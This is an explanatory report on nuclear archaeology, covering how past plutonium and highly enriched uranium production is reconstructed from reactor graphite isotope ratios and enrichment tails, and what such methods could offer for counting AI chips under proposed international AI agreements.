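# Reconstructing past production of fissile material, and what it offers for accounting of AI chips

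## What are fissile stocks, and why reconstruct how much was made?

Fissile material can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The fissile materials used in weapons are plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), which are much harder and more expensive to obtain than any other part of a bomb. From the 1940s onward, a few states made both, mostly in secret and without publishing the quantities. A state's fissile stock is all the material it still has, including the metal in warheads, material in storage, naval reactor fuel and scrap. The United States and Russia hold nearly all of the world total. *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2014) puts their joint share at over 95 percent as of early 2012, with roughly 740 tonnes of HEU in each country.

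Outsiders cannot weigh these stocks, and the governments that own them have incomplete records. Analysts therefore try to estimate how much a state made, then work out how much it should still have. When they do this using records and physical evidence at the production sites, the work is called nuclear archaeology.

### Plutonium

Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Reactors make it from uranium, which is mostly uranium-238 with a little uranium-235. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it gives off heat and about 2.4 neutrons. In a reactor running steadily, one of those neutrons on average splits another uranium-235 nucleus, about 0.4 are lost to absorptions that cause no fission, and about one enters a uranium-238 nucleus. That nucleus becomes uranium-239, which decays with a half-life of 24 minutes into neptunium-239. The neptunium then decays with a half-life of 2.4 days into plutonium-239.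 Workers later dissolve the irradiated uranium and separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing.

As a rule of thumb, a reactor makes about one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it sustains for a day. Producing that much heat takes the fission of about one gram of uranium, and each fission leads to about one new plutonium atom. A reactor that ran at 250 megawatts for 300 days would therefore have made about 75 kg of plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, uses 8 kg of plutonium as its "significant quantity", a planning figure for one weapon's worth, so this reactor would have made about nine significant quantities. Anyone with a trustworthy record of a reactor's heat output can make the same estimate.

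Neutrons also offer a measure that does not depend on the logbook. Physicists call the number of neutrons crossing a unit area each second the flux, and the total over the whole life of the reactor the fluence:

Φ = ∫ φ(t) dt

where φ is the flux and Φ the fluence. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, gives a flux of about 10¹³ neutrons per square centimetre per second for the typical production reactor, whose core is a large block of graphite that slows the neutrons down. Forty years at half capacity would bring the fluence to about 6 × 10²¹ per square centimetre. A reactor that had run for a single production cycle would have a fluence about a hundred times smaller. This matters because the neutrons that make plutonium also pass through the permanent parts of the core, where some of them alter atoms for good.

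### Highly enriched uranium

Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235 by weight. Enrichment plants raise that share by exploiting the tiny difference in mass between the isotopes, usually by gaseous diffusion or in centrifuges. Each pass achieves very little, so engineers connect many stages in series. Natural uranium enters as the feed. A small stream richer in uranium-235 leaves as the product, and a much larger depleted stream leaves as the tails, which mostly stay in storage near the plant. Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and most power reactors use LEU enriched to a few percent. Uranium with 20 percent or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU). Weapons material is typically about 93 percent uranium-235. The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in HEU.

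Two balances tie the streams together, one for total mass and one for uranium-235:

F = P + T

x<sub>F</sub>F = x<sub>P</sub>P + x<sub>T</sub>T

F, P and T are the masses of feed, product and tails, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that stream. If the tails contain 0.2 percent uranium-235, making one kilogram of 93 percent HEU requires about 182 kg of natural uranium. In Fetter's example, a tonne of such tails could be left over from making either 5.5 kg of weapons-grade HEU or 220 kg of 3 percent reactor fuel, so the weight of the tails does not show which was made.

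Feed is one input and effort is the other. The standard measure of effort is the separative work unit (SWU), which has the same meaning for every enrichment technology. Engineers assign each stream a value per kilogram that depends only on its composition, and the work is the value that comes out less the value that went in:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

W = P·V(x<sub>P</sub>) + T·V(x<sub>T</sub>) − F·V(x<sub>F</sub>)

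W is in SWU when masses are in kilograms. At 0.2 percent tails, the formula gives about 236 SWU for a kilogram of 93 percent HEU and 4.3 SWU for a kilogram of 3 percent LEU. The 5.5 kg of HEU in Fetter's example therefore took about 1,300 SWU to produce, and the 220 kg of LEU about 950. An analyst who knows a plant's capacity in SWU per year and how long it ran can calculate the most HEU it could have made. Actual output may have been far lower, though, because operators can convert a plant between making a small flow of HEU and a large flow of LEU, and Fetter warns that inspectors might not detect the conversion afterwards.

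### From production to stock

Why go through production at all, when inspectors could count what is there? Inspectors can only count what the owner shows them. If a state presents 60 tonnes of plutonium and the scales confirm 60 tonnes, the visitors have learned that the 60 tonnes exist and nothing about a sixty-first. Wood and colleagues put the point in terms of security: nobody can be sure that all fissile material is safe without a clear idea of what "all" means. Production supplies that idea, because every gram in a stock once came out of some reactor or enrichment plant. What a state should still hold follows by subtraction:

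expected stock = production − uses − losses

To calculate the expected stock, analysts add what the state bought or received from abroad to what it produced, then subtract uses and losses. Uses include nuclear tests, reactor fuel and transfers to other countries. Losses include waste, residues in pipes and equipment, and radioactive decay. The inventory difference is the gap between the expected stock and the measured one. A gap near zero is reassuring only if the production estimate is independent and accurate. Wood and colleagues likewise consider the inventory difference useful only when the production estimate is accurate.

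Any error in the production figure carries through the subtraction into the expected stock, where it is proportionally larger because the stock is smaller than the total ever made. Independent estimates of Russian plutonium that Wood and colleagues cite have an uncertainty of 8 tonnes, about 6 percent of production. That is a thousand significant quantities of 8 kg each. For Russian HEU the uncertainty is 120 tonnes, or thousands more significant quantities.

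Estimates of past production would test the claims in a state's declaration, which is its own statement of what it has produced, used and still holds. The first declaration under an agreement is called the baseline declaration, and inspectors check all later changes against it. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can largely test correctness by visiting the listed places and measuring, but completeness depends on whether there are places or material that are not on any list.

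As Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, states without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors regularly check the declared accounts by measurement and surveillance. The early system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon while under inspection. Governments then strengthened the rules, making it easier for inspectors to follow up tips about suspect sites. Baker reports no known major failure under the stronger rules, but an undeclared programme that nobody found would not appear in that count.

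### The problem Fetter posed

When Fetter wrote, the United States and Russia had agreed to cut some 50,000 warheads to fewer than 10,000, and several states had stopped pursuing nuclear weapons or were under pressure to do so. Some of these states had to account for their past nuclear activities. North Korea claimed that it had run its reactor only at low power, had never refuelled it and had separated no plutonium. Western intelligence analysts doubted this, and some believed that the country already had a significant quantity of plutonium. Others questioned South Africa's account of how much HEU it had made. Fetter asked how anyone could know that such disclosures were complete, when a government might be tempted to keep enough material for a dozen bombs "just in case".

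In his procedure, inspectors would first request a detailed production history and then the original operating records. For a reactor, these include the fuel loadings, the power level over time, and coolant flows and temperatures. Inspectors would compare these records with one another and with records from elsewhere in the chain, such as uranium mining, fuel fabrication, electricity use and reprocessing. A consistent false history is hard to invent, but people who know the plant well could do it. A state hiding a little plutonium could write a history in which the reactor reached its present condition without ever being refuelled, and conceal the spent fuel. A state hiding HEU could claim to have used the same feed and separative work to make LEU.

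Forensic laboratories can date paper and ink and compare signatures, but a recent programme probably kept its records in computer files, which its staff could alter without trace. Even a genuine record may be wrong, either deliberately or through carelessness. Inspecting the buildings reveals little about past production, since the same plant could have had many different operating histories.

Fetter expected most declarations to be honest and most records to support them. Where doubt remained, he wanted evidence of how the plants had run that their owners could not easily alter. He proposed using the long-lived radioactive atoms that neutrons create in a reactor's permanent structure and the isotopic composition of enrichment tails. A state that wanted to disarm and be believed could then offer this physical evidence alongside its records. The evidence can help show how much material was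 made but cannot by itself show where it went, so the state would still have to document how the material was used or lost.

### Why AI agreements would need a count of chips

Some recent proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence face the same difficulty with AI chips, which are processors built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts express computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips, or H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets the unit at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The conversion ignores memory, which also affects what a chip can do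 in training, though Scher and colleagues judge that it matters less than speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens a registry of chips to the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material, since both concern countable goods from a concentrated supply chain.

The proposals differ in what states would have to declare. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have countries report where their AI data centres are, count the chips inside and keep a registry up to date, while inspectors confirm that a random sample of the listed chips is present. The draft treaty is stricter. Within 120 days of its entry into force, each party would submit a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of H100s in 2025), with location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and would update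 it at least every 90 days. Under both proposals states declare what they hold, so neither declaration can show by itself that no chips were left out. Scher and colleagues argue that old chips would still matter even if new ones, which are easier to track from the factory, soon far outnumbered them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not on their share of the total. Scher and Thiergart noted that millions of chips already existed with, to their knowledge, no central tracking. Searching for hidden sites would not reliably find these chips, because according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), if a state actively conceals its facilities, no one could rule out that it has one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The remaining option is to compare the register with the number of chips ever made and sold, and the draft treaty would use several years of sales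 records from manufacturers and distributors to do this.

A government that wanted to hide chips could falsify sales records as easily as a reactor log. No state has yet accepted such a count, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. If it ever does, negotiators will need a figure for past chip output that does not depend on what the inspected party declares. Which methods for reconstructing fissile production could work for chips?

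## How does reactor graphite show how much plutonium a reactor made?

The best-tested way to reconstruct past plutonium production works on graphite reactors. Operators change the fuel many times, but the graphite normally stays in place from start-up to shutdown, so it receives neutrons from every production run. The graphite isotope ratio method uses impurities in the graphite to measure how many neutrons it received per unit area (the fluence), and from that estimates how much plutonium the reactor made over its life. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, developed the method in the 1990s. Russia was the obvious place to use it, since all thirteen Russian reactors that made weapons plutonium had graphite cores.

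### From impurities to fluence

Impurities absorb neutrons that the chain reaction needs, so manufacturers purify reactor graphite until its impurities together absorb no more neutrons than about 2 parts per million of boron would. Traces of boron, titanium, calcium and other elements remain. Boron has two natural isotopes, boron-10 and boron-11. A boron-10 nucleus breaks up into lithium and helium when it captures a slow neutron, whereas boron-11 hardly reacts, so the boron-10 disappears as the fluence grows.

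An analyst who measured only the boron-10 could not tell whether neutrons had destroyed most of it or the graphite had contained little to begin with. Starting amounts differ enormously. For six grades of graphite from Hanford, the site of the first US production reactors, Wood, Reid and colleagues (2002), in *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium*, list titanium contents from 0.001 to 8.2 parts per million. The isotopes of one element, on the other hand, occur in nearly the same proportions throughout nature. Fresh graphite of any grade has about 0.248 boron-10 atoms for every boron-11 atom. If a sample started with an unknown number N of boron-11 atoms, it also started with 0.248N atoms of boron-10. After irradiation it has 0.248N × e<sup>−σΦ</sup> atoms of boron-10 and still about N of boron-11. Dividing one by the other cancels N:

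boron-10 / boron-11 = 0.248 × e<sup>−σΦ</sup>

Here Φ is the fluence and σ the cross-section, which expresses how readily a nucleus captures neutrons as an area in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Cliff, Frank and colleagues (2005), in *Isotope Ratio Method Analysis of the Ford Nuclear Reactor*, give boron-10 a cross-section of 3,838 barns for thermal neutrons, which are neutrons that collisions have slowed until they move about as fast as the surrounding atoms. Suppose a laboratory finds a ratio of 0.124, half the natural value. Then

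Φ = ln 2 / σ = 0.693 / (3.838 × 10⁻²¹ cm²) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁰ neutrons per cm²

At the flux that Fetter gives for a typical production reactor, the graphite would reach this fluence after about 210 days at full power.

A real core needs a different value of σ. Neutrons in a core have a wide range of energies, and boron-10 captures fast neutrons much less readily than slow ones. Analysts therefore average the cross-section over all the energies, weighting each by the flux φ(E) at the sampling point:

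σ̄ = ∫ σ(E) φ(E) dE / ∫ φ(E) dE

The correction is large. *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021) simulated the graphite reactor at Yongbyon up to a fluence of 1.95 × 10²¹ per square centimetre, at which point the graphite had 44.9 boron-11 atoms for each boron-10 atom. Putting those two numbers into the formula gives an average cross-section of about 1,240 barns, about a third of the thermal value of 3,838 barns. Using the thermal value instead would give a fluence of only 6.3 × 10²⁰ per square centimetre.

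### Why each element works only in a certain range

De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt require both isotopes in a measured ratio to be stable or very long-lived, so that the ratio depends on fluence and not on time. Both must belong to the same element, and at least one must absorb neutrons appreciably. Other elements in the graphite must not turn into either isotope in significant amounts. The graphite must contain traces of the chosen element, which cannot be a noble gas because noble gases can leak out.

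Among the pairs that remain, the best choice depends on how strongly the ratio R responds to fluence. The sensitivity factor expresses this:

SF = |dR/dΦ| × Φ/R = |d ln R / d ln Φ|

A relative error in the measured ratio becomes a relative error in the fluence after division by this factor:

ΔΦ/Φ = (1/SF) × ΔR/R

For boron, the exponential formula gives a sensitivity factor of σΦ. When half the boron-10 is gone, the factor is 0.69, and a 1 percent error in the ratio leads to a 1.4 percent error in the fluence. At a hundredth of that fluence, the factor is only 0.007, and the same error in the ratio leads to an error larger than the fluence itself. For an element with a smaller cross-section, this problem persists up to much higher fluences. The table lists cross-sections from Cliff and colleagues, along with the fluence at which half the absorbing isotope would be gone.

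| Element | Ratio | Thermal cross-section of the absorbing isotope | Fluence that uses up half of it (neutrons per cm²) | Useful range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | boron-10 / boron-11 | 3,838 barns | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | low |
| Lithium | lithium-6 / lithium-7 | 941 barns | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | low to intermediate |
| Chlorine | chlorine-36 / chlorine-35 | 43.6 barns | 1.6 × 10²² | intermediate |
| Titanium | titanium-48 / titanium-49 | 7.9 barns | 8.8 × 10²² | intermediate to high |

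Titanium is useful well before half its titanium-48 is gone. At the fluence of Fetter's forty-year reactor, 6 × 10²¹, neutron capture would have turned less than 5 percent of the titanium-48 into titanium-49. But natural titanium has over thirteen atoms of titanium-48 for each atom of titanium-49, so this adds about 60 percent to the titanium-49, and the ratio falls from 13.6 to about 8. Less than a thousandth of the boron-10 would be left at that fluence. Chlorine-36 hardly exists in nature, so its ratio starts at practically zero and rises almost in proportion to the fluence. Uranium and plutonium each have several usable ratios, which together cover the whole range.

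Some isotope ratios stop changing as fluence rises. Neutrons destroy samarium-149 very quickly, but captures in samarium-148 keep producing a little more of it, and the two rates balance at a fluence of about 4 × 10²⁰. Beyond that point the ratio of samarium-148 to samarium-149 stays almost constant, so its sensitivity factor falls towards zero and the error in the estimated fluence grows without limit. The pair is therefore useless for a reactor with a long history, though it would work well if the owner had replaced the graphite shortly before the last production run.

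In the Yongbyon simulation, which ends with 77 kg of plutonium, a 1 percent measurement error changes the plutonium estimate by 0.6 kg if the laboratory uses boron and by 5.6 kg if it uses samarium-147 and samarium-148. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt assume that North Korea needs 5 kg or less for a weapon, so the samarium error alone could hide enough plutonium for one.

### Coring, cleaning and measuring

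Machines for sampling graphite already existed, because operators had long cored their reactors to check how the graphite was ageing. *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer* (Gesh, 2004) describes a tool that goes down an empty fuel channel and cuts a plug about 1 cm across and 2 cm long from the wall. The crew records exactly where each plug came from, since a fluence is of little use without its position in the core.

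Technicians next clean the plug, because leaking fuel may have left uranium and plutonium on the channel wall, and boron and lithium are common everywhere. They vacuum it, blast it with pellets of frozen carbon dioxide or etch its surface with a plasma. Stray boron distorts the measurement more as the original boron-10 disappears. At the centre of one row of samples from the Ford research reactor, Cliff and colleagues measured a boron ratio of 0.00016. If 1 percent of the boron in that sample had been ordinary boron from outside, the measured ratio would have been about 0.0026, and the fluence estimate would have been more than a third too low. The highest fluence that boron can measure therefore depends on how clean the sample is, as well as on boron's cross-section.

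The laboratory then counts the isotopes by mass spectrometry, which separates atoms by weight. For boron, analysts usually fire a beam of ions at a small patch of the surface and weigh what comes off, which leaves the sample nearly intact. For titanium, uranium and plutonium, they generally use thermal ionisation, which consumes the sample. Chemists dissolve the graphite or its ash, isolate the element and ionise it by heating. In PNNL's trials with graphite from Hanford and from the French G-2 reactor, thermal ionisation measured isotope ratios with errors between a few tenths of a percent and one percent, using as little as 100 billionths of a gram of the element. Wood and colleagues considered these errors insignificant compared with the other uncertainties.

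### From one sample to the whole core

Each isotope ratio applies to one spot in the graphite. To estimate plutonium production from it, analysts use a lattice physics code to model a single cell of the core, meaning one fuel channel and the graphite around it. The code calculates the neutron flux at every energy and tracks how the impurities and the fuel change during irradiation. This gives a curve relating the isotope ratio at the sampling point to the grams of plutonium made per centimetre of the neighbouring fuel.

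Gesh shows such curves for BEPO, a British experimental reactor. Boron and uranium ratios from one position both matched a cumulative 0.16 grams of plutonium per centimetre of fuel. The corresponding neutron fluence, about 10²¹ per square centimetre, agreed well with the recorded peak for that core. Agreement between the two elements is a useful check because they respond to neutrons differently, and contamination would be unlikely to shift both estimates by the same amount.

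For the whole core, analysts need the plutonium at places where nobody took a sample. A large core may have 2,000 channels, each about 600 cm long, so an average of 0.1 grams per centimetre would add up to 120 kg. Sampling every channel is impractical, but neutrons travel far in graphite before they collide, and this keeps the fluence smooth from one channel to the next. Analysts can therefore describe the local plutonium production p as a sum of a few smooth functions f<sub>k</sub> of position and choose the coefficients c<sub>k</sub> that best fit the sampled values:

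p(x, y, z) ≈ Σ<sub>k</sub> c<sub>k</sub> f<sub>k</sub>(x, y, z)

This is ordinary regression, with more weight on samples with smaller errors. Adding up p along every channel gives the reactor's total. In Gesh's simulated example, measurements with random errors of up to 10 percent gave a fitted curve within 1 percent of the true one, because errors at different points partly cancel.

The choice of functions can also introduce error, because control rods and uneven fuel loading distort the shape. To address this, Heasler, Burr and colleagues (2006), in *Estimation procedures and error analysis for inferring the total plutonium*, calculate the expected shape for the particular reactor and include it among the functions to fit. A few samples then serve mainly to set the scale of the calculated shape if it is accurate, and the other functions let the measurements correct it if it is not.

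### The blind test at Trawsfynydd

PNNL tested the whole procedure between 1995 and 1997 on Unit II at Trawsfynydd in Wales, a commercial gas-cooled reactor that had begun decommissioning. The team collected graphite from 90 positions and based its estimate largely on the titanium in it. Nuclear Electric, the operator, supplied the reactor's design, fuel management history and operating conditions, but withheld its own plutonium figure until the team had finished its estimate.

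The estimate was 3.63 tonnes, with a standard error of 5.2 percent. Wood and colleagues report that it was within 0.3 percent of the operator's declared production, which Gesh says came from fuel reprocessing records. The test finished in the 1990s, but the full report, *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate* by Reid, Gerlach and colleagues, did not become public until November 2009.

The estimate came this close partly by luck. If the standard error was 5.2 percent, an estimate would fall within 0.3 percent of the truth only about one time in twenty. The stated error may have been too cautious, but one trial is not enough to tell. The team also needed special statistical techniques to correct a bias in its measurements, because the graphite contained so little titanium. The operator's figure was also an imperfect benchmark. In May 1993, according to Hansard (1993), the official record of the UK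 Parliament, a minister said that estimates of the plutonium in Trawsfynydd's discharged fuel before 1986–87 "could be produced only at disproportionate cost".

Even so, the test was demanding. The operator knew the answer but the analysts did not, and errors in sampling, chemistry, reactor physics and statistics could all have affected the result. The test did not show how the method would perform with an uncooperative owner, because Nuclear Electric had given the analysts an honest operating history.

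A joint US and British team went back to Trawsfynydd in July 2022, this time to Reactor 1. *Trepanning Graphite Samples at a Shutdown Magnox Reactor* (Bowerman, Boyd and colleagues) describes how the team cut 48 samples from four fuel channels within five weeks. The samples came from 12 to 20 metres below the operating floor, and the team had to know the position of each to within 6 mm. US laboratories were to use 24 samples to estimate the total energy the reactor had produced, and the site operator wanted the rest for planning the decommissioning. The paper predates the analysis, so it contains no energy or plutonium estimate. The exercise did show that a trained crew can collect the graphite more than thirty years after shutdown.

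### Why the accuracy figures differ

Published accuracy figures range from 0.3 to 16 percent. Some are calculated errors for graphite reactors, and others are differences between an estimate and an operator's record. The 3 to 7 percent range in Gasner and Glaser's *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors* (2011) comes from earlier work on graphite, not their own calculations.

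| Figure | What it measures | Reactor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 7% | calculated standard error | generic graphite reactor, 30 samples, one element, little known about its operation | Wood and colleagues, 2002 |
| 2.55% | calculated standard error | one graphite reactor, with realistic knowledge of its operation | Wood and colleagues, 2002 |
| 5.2% | calculated standard error | Trawsfynydd Unit II, 90 sample positions | Wood and colleagues, 2002 |
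| 0.3% | difference from the operator's figure | Trawsfynydd Unit II | Wood and colleagues, 2002 |
| under 2% | standard error that PNNL claims | well-characterised graphite reactors | Wood and colleagues, 2014 |
| 3–7% | standard error quoted from earlier work | graphite reactors | Gasner and Glaser |
| 16% high | difference from the operator's figure, in energy | Ford research reactor, preliminary run | Cliff and colleagues |

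Most of the spread comes from how much the analysts know about the reactor. In the two calculations from 2002, knowing the temperature of the graphite only to within a range of 400 degrees Celsius contributes an error of 3.0 percent, and narrowing the range to 40 degrees reduces this to 0.3 percent. Better knowledge of how long the fuel stayed in the reactor reduces its contribution from 2.2 to 0.6 percent. The largest source of error in both calculations is the nuclear cross-sections, at 4.8 percent in the cautious version and 2.4 percent in the realistic one.

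In that simple model, even perfect operating records would not have brought the total error much below 2.4 percent, so PNNL's later figure of under 2 percent would require a better method as well as better records. By 2014 the laboratory could use several indicator elements in one reactor, which Wood and colleagues expected to reduce the error greatly. Cliff and colleagues wrote that tests on graphite reactors had achieved errors below 2 percent. But these PNNL staff were describing their own laboratory's method, and its 2014 list of milestones includes only one full-scale test on a graphite reactor, at Trawsfynydd. For an inspector with poor records, 7 percent is the safer error to expect.

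The Ford reactor at the University of Michigan had a water-moderated core of 2 megawatts. Cliff's team sampled metal plates that the university had installed beside the core in 1991–92 and estimated how much energy the reactor had produced since then. The average estimate from five positions was 5,570 megawatt-days, compared with the university's figure of about 4,800. The boron and chlorine estimates agreed to within about 3 percent at every position, but the estimates ranged from about 4,740 to 6,060 megawatt-days between positions, even though all five samples had been in the reactor for the same years. The error evidently came from the model that converted fluence to energy, not from the isotope measurements. The model did not account for how operators had loaded the fuel to keep the flux even, and its simplified physics worked poorly at boundaries between materials. The team had expected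 errors of 10 to 20 percent for this kind of reactor.

Even a small percentage uncertainty can leave a lot of plutonium in doubt. At Trawsfynydd, 5.2 percent of 3.63 tonnes is about 190 kg, or roughly 24 significant quantities, and 2 percent would be about nine. The method estimates how much plutonium formed in the fuel, but weapons need plutonium that a reprocessing plant has extracted. Experience at Hanford suggests that reprocessing recovers between 95 and 99 percent, depending on the process and the batch. This loss adds an uncertainty of 1 to 2 percent of production. Wood and colleagues treat that as a practical limit, beyond which greater precision in the graphite work has little value.

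### Replaced graphite and accidents

Gesh calls the method resistant to tampering because only neutrons can shift the ratios in the right way. But it works only if the graphite has stayed in place. In Russian production reactors, operators replaced the graphite sleeves that line the fuel channels, so a sleeve received only part of the reactor's lifetime fluence. The sleeves are about 1 cm thick and the samples from the blocks behind them are several centimetres long, so a careful crew is unlikely to confuse the two. Replacing the blocks would erase the record, though an inspector who suspected a recent replacement could check for it with a short-range ratio such as samarium-148 to samarium-149.

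Accidents can also distort the isotope record. Cooling water leaked into the graphite of several Russian reactors, and in some cases fuel melted into it. Leaking water may bring in fresh impurities with natural isotope ratios, which partly reset the record in the affected zone and make the fluence look too low. Melted fuel rules out uranium and plutonium as indicators there and may have changed the neutron flux nearby. Inspectors could sample outside the damaged zones. They might also be able to separate the original impurities, which occur as tiny oxide clusters in the graphite, from later ones.

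### Heavy-water reactors

Several states, including the United States at its Savannah River site, made plutonium in reactors that use heavy water instead of graphite to slow neutrons. Operators can drain and replace heavy water, so it provides no lasting record. Israel, India and Pakistan relied on such reactors more than the earlier nuclear states did.

Gasner and Glaser proposed sampling the metal of the calandria instead. The calandria is the vessel that holds the heavy water, and its tubes surround the fuel at many points in the core. They modelled NRX, a Canadian reactor whose design India copied for CIRUS, which produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test. NRX's calandria is aluminium, and even high-purity aluminium contains traces of titanium, boron, iron and nickel. The neutron fluence can reach several times 10²², far more than in graphite reactors. Boron-10 disappears too early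 to be much use, so they recommended chlorine, calcium, titanium and nickel.

They also changed how to estimate the total. An inspector would take samples along one channel, work out its average fluence and use a computer model of the core to estimate the whole reactor's production from that channel alone. Each further channel would give another estimate, which the inspector could compare and combine with the others. This would suit a site where the owner opens only a few channels, but each estimate relies heavily on the core model, the part that caused trouble at the Ford reactor. In 2011 the approach had not been field-tested. By 2014, Wood and colleagues could list a 2012 proof of principle for heavy-water reactors and demonstrations on research reactors, but no blind test on a heavy-water production reactor.

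### Plutonium or tritium?

Fluence measures how many neutrons passed through the core, not what they made. A reactor can also make tritium, the radioactive hydrogen isotope that boosts the yield of nuclear weapons, if its operators load lithium targets in place of uranium. Lithium-6 splits into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron. A state could therefore claim that some of a high fluence went into making tritium, and a fluence measurement could not disprove this. The problem also affects graphite reactors, since the United Kingdom and China both made tritium in theirs.

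de Troullioud de Lanversin, Göttsche and Glaser (2018), in *Nuclear Archaeology to Distinguish Plutonium and Tritium Production Modes in Heavy-Water Reactors*, suggested looking at the energies of the neutrons as well as their number. Plutonium production puts much more uranium-238 and plutonium-239 in the core, and these absorb many of the neutrons at intermediate energies, just above the thermal range. Hafnium and tungsten have isotopes that capture neutrons strongly at those energies, so their ratios change at different rates in the two modes. An inspector would first find the fluence from a ratio that hardly depends on the mode, such as titanium-50 to titanium-49. The next step is to calculate what the hafnium or tungsten ratio should be at that fluence if the declaration is true, and to compare this with the measured value.

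The simulations used fuel and target designs from Savannah River and a reactor power of 2,400 megawatts. In one scenario, a state declares 300 days of tritium production but makes about 626 kg of plutonium instead, and the hafnium ratio is 31 percent below the expected value. In another, the state declares 4,000 days of tritium production but hides plutonium campaigns of 800 and 400 days among them, which produce about 2.5 tonnes of plutonium. The tungsten ratio is then 21 percent below the expected value.

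The differences are large compared with the errors of mass spectrometry, but an inspector would also face errors in the reactor model, which the scenarios leave out. Both simulations assume an infinite pattern of identical fuel assemblies, whereas neutron energies in a real core vary from place to place. Inspectors would need to know where each sample came from, and they would need a permanent part that contains the right elements. The aluminium common in these reactors contains neither hafnium nor tungsten. Zirconium alloys contain both, but they are usually used as cladding on fuel, which operators regularly remove. At Savannah River's power density, hafnium would be useful for up to about four years, and tungsten only after about six. de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues call their paper mainly conceptual. Until someone tests the idea on a real reactor, the graphite method gives only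 an upper limit on plutonium wherever a state may also have made tritium.

### Use in practice, and access to the cores

No state has used the method to support a public account of its production. None of the existing declarations mentions nuclear archaeology, according to a recent review, *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*. Russia came closest to a trial. In May 2001, 47 specialists, most of them from seven Russian institutes, met in Moscow and judged the method technically sound, and one institute offered a reactor at Obninsk for an evaluation. But Russia treated its total plutonium production as a state secret, so a method that would reveal it was unwelcome. Wood and colleagues suggested that Russian experts first test the method privately, without revealing any production figures.

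Reactor cores are becoming harder to reach. Owners seal shut-down reactors to contain radioactivity, and by 2002 workers at one Russian reactor had poured concrete over the top of the graphite. Sampling a closed Hanford reactor would have cost nearly $1 million in 1995, partly because crews would first have had to remove metal liners from the channels. The Trawsfynydd samples cost $146,000 in the same decade. When the team returned to Wales in 2022, a weatherproof roof covered the top of Reactor 1, and the operator had adapted only 16 of its 241 access pipes for entry.

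Dismantling a reactor is a greater obstacle to this method than sealing it. The British authorities are preparing Trawsfynydd for continuous dismantling, and the 2022 samples will help them plan it. Dismantling would leave the isotope ratios in each block intact, but without a reliable record of where each block stood, analysts would find it much harder to fit the fluence across the core and calculate total plutonium production.

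## Can past uranium enrichment be reconstructed from what the plants left behind?

Enrichment only sorts isotopes already in the uranium, so an enrichment plant has no equivalent of a reactor's graphite. After shutdown, the owner has the product, the tails and the machinery. PNNL looked for usable traces in enrichment plants in the early 1990s, when it also began its work on graphite. According to Wood and colleagues, the laboratory found none from which an analyst could readily work out past HEU production, and it moved its resources to plutonium.

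### One tonne of tails, several possible products

Tails are the obvious place to start, because more than 99 percent of the uranium that enters an HEU plant comes out as tails. But their weight does not identify the product, as in Fetter's example of a tonne of tails at 0.2 percent uranium-235. If the plant turned natural uranium into 93 percent HEU, the balances for total mass and uranium-235 combine to give the amount of product:

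P = T × (x<sub>F</sub> − x<sub>T</sub>) / (x<sub>P</sub> − x<sub>F</sub>) = 1,000 kg × (0.711 − 0.2) / (93 − 0.711) ≈ 5.5 kg

The feed would have been about 1,005.5 kg, containing 7.15 kg of uranium-235, of which 5.15 kg went into the HEU and 2 kg stayed in the tails. Replacing 93 with 3 in the formula gives about 220 kg of LEU. Fetter's third possibility is 640 kg of 1 percent uranium, which the United States used as reactor fuel at Hanford. That figure seems to be a mistake, because a tonne of feed would yield 640 kg, while the formula gives about 1,770 kg for a tonne of tails.

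| Product | Amount per tonne of tails | Feed needed | Separative work | Uranium-234 left in the tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% HEU | 5.5 kg | 1,006 kg | 1,300 SWU | 6.4 g |
| 3% LEU | 220 kg | 1,220 kg | 950 SWU | 7.2 g |
| 1% uranium | 1,770 kg | 2,770 kg | 670 SWU | 8.3 g |

An inspector would have to take the feed and the separative work from the owner's records. A laboratory can measure the quantity in the last column, whose values come from Fetter's calculations.

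### Why uranium-234 depends on the product

An enrichment plant's tails can depend on what the plant made because natural uranium contains a third isotope, uranium-234, at about 54 g per tonne. If there were only two isotopes, engineers could arrange the stages so that any two streams had the same composition where they met, and they would want to, since mixing unlike streams wastes separative work. The tails would then be the same whatever the plant had made. But uranium-234 is lighter than uranium-235, so each stage separates it from uranium-238 about a third more strongly, and no arrangement can match all three isotopes at once.

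The feed enters partway along the cascade. Above that point, in the enriching section, each stage sends its depleted stream back down towards the feed. Engineers match the uranium-235 concentration of the returning stream to that of the feed, but its uranium-234 concentration is lower because a larger share of that isotope has moved up towards the product. The stream then flows into the lower part of the cascade and eventually into the tails. Making HEU takes a longer enriching section than making LEU, so the shortfall in uranium-234 is larger.

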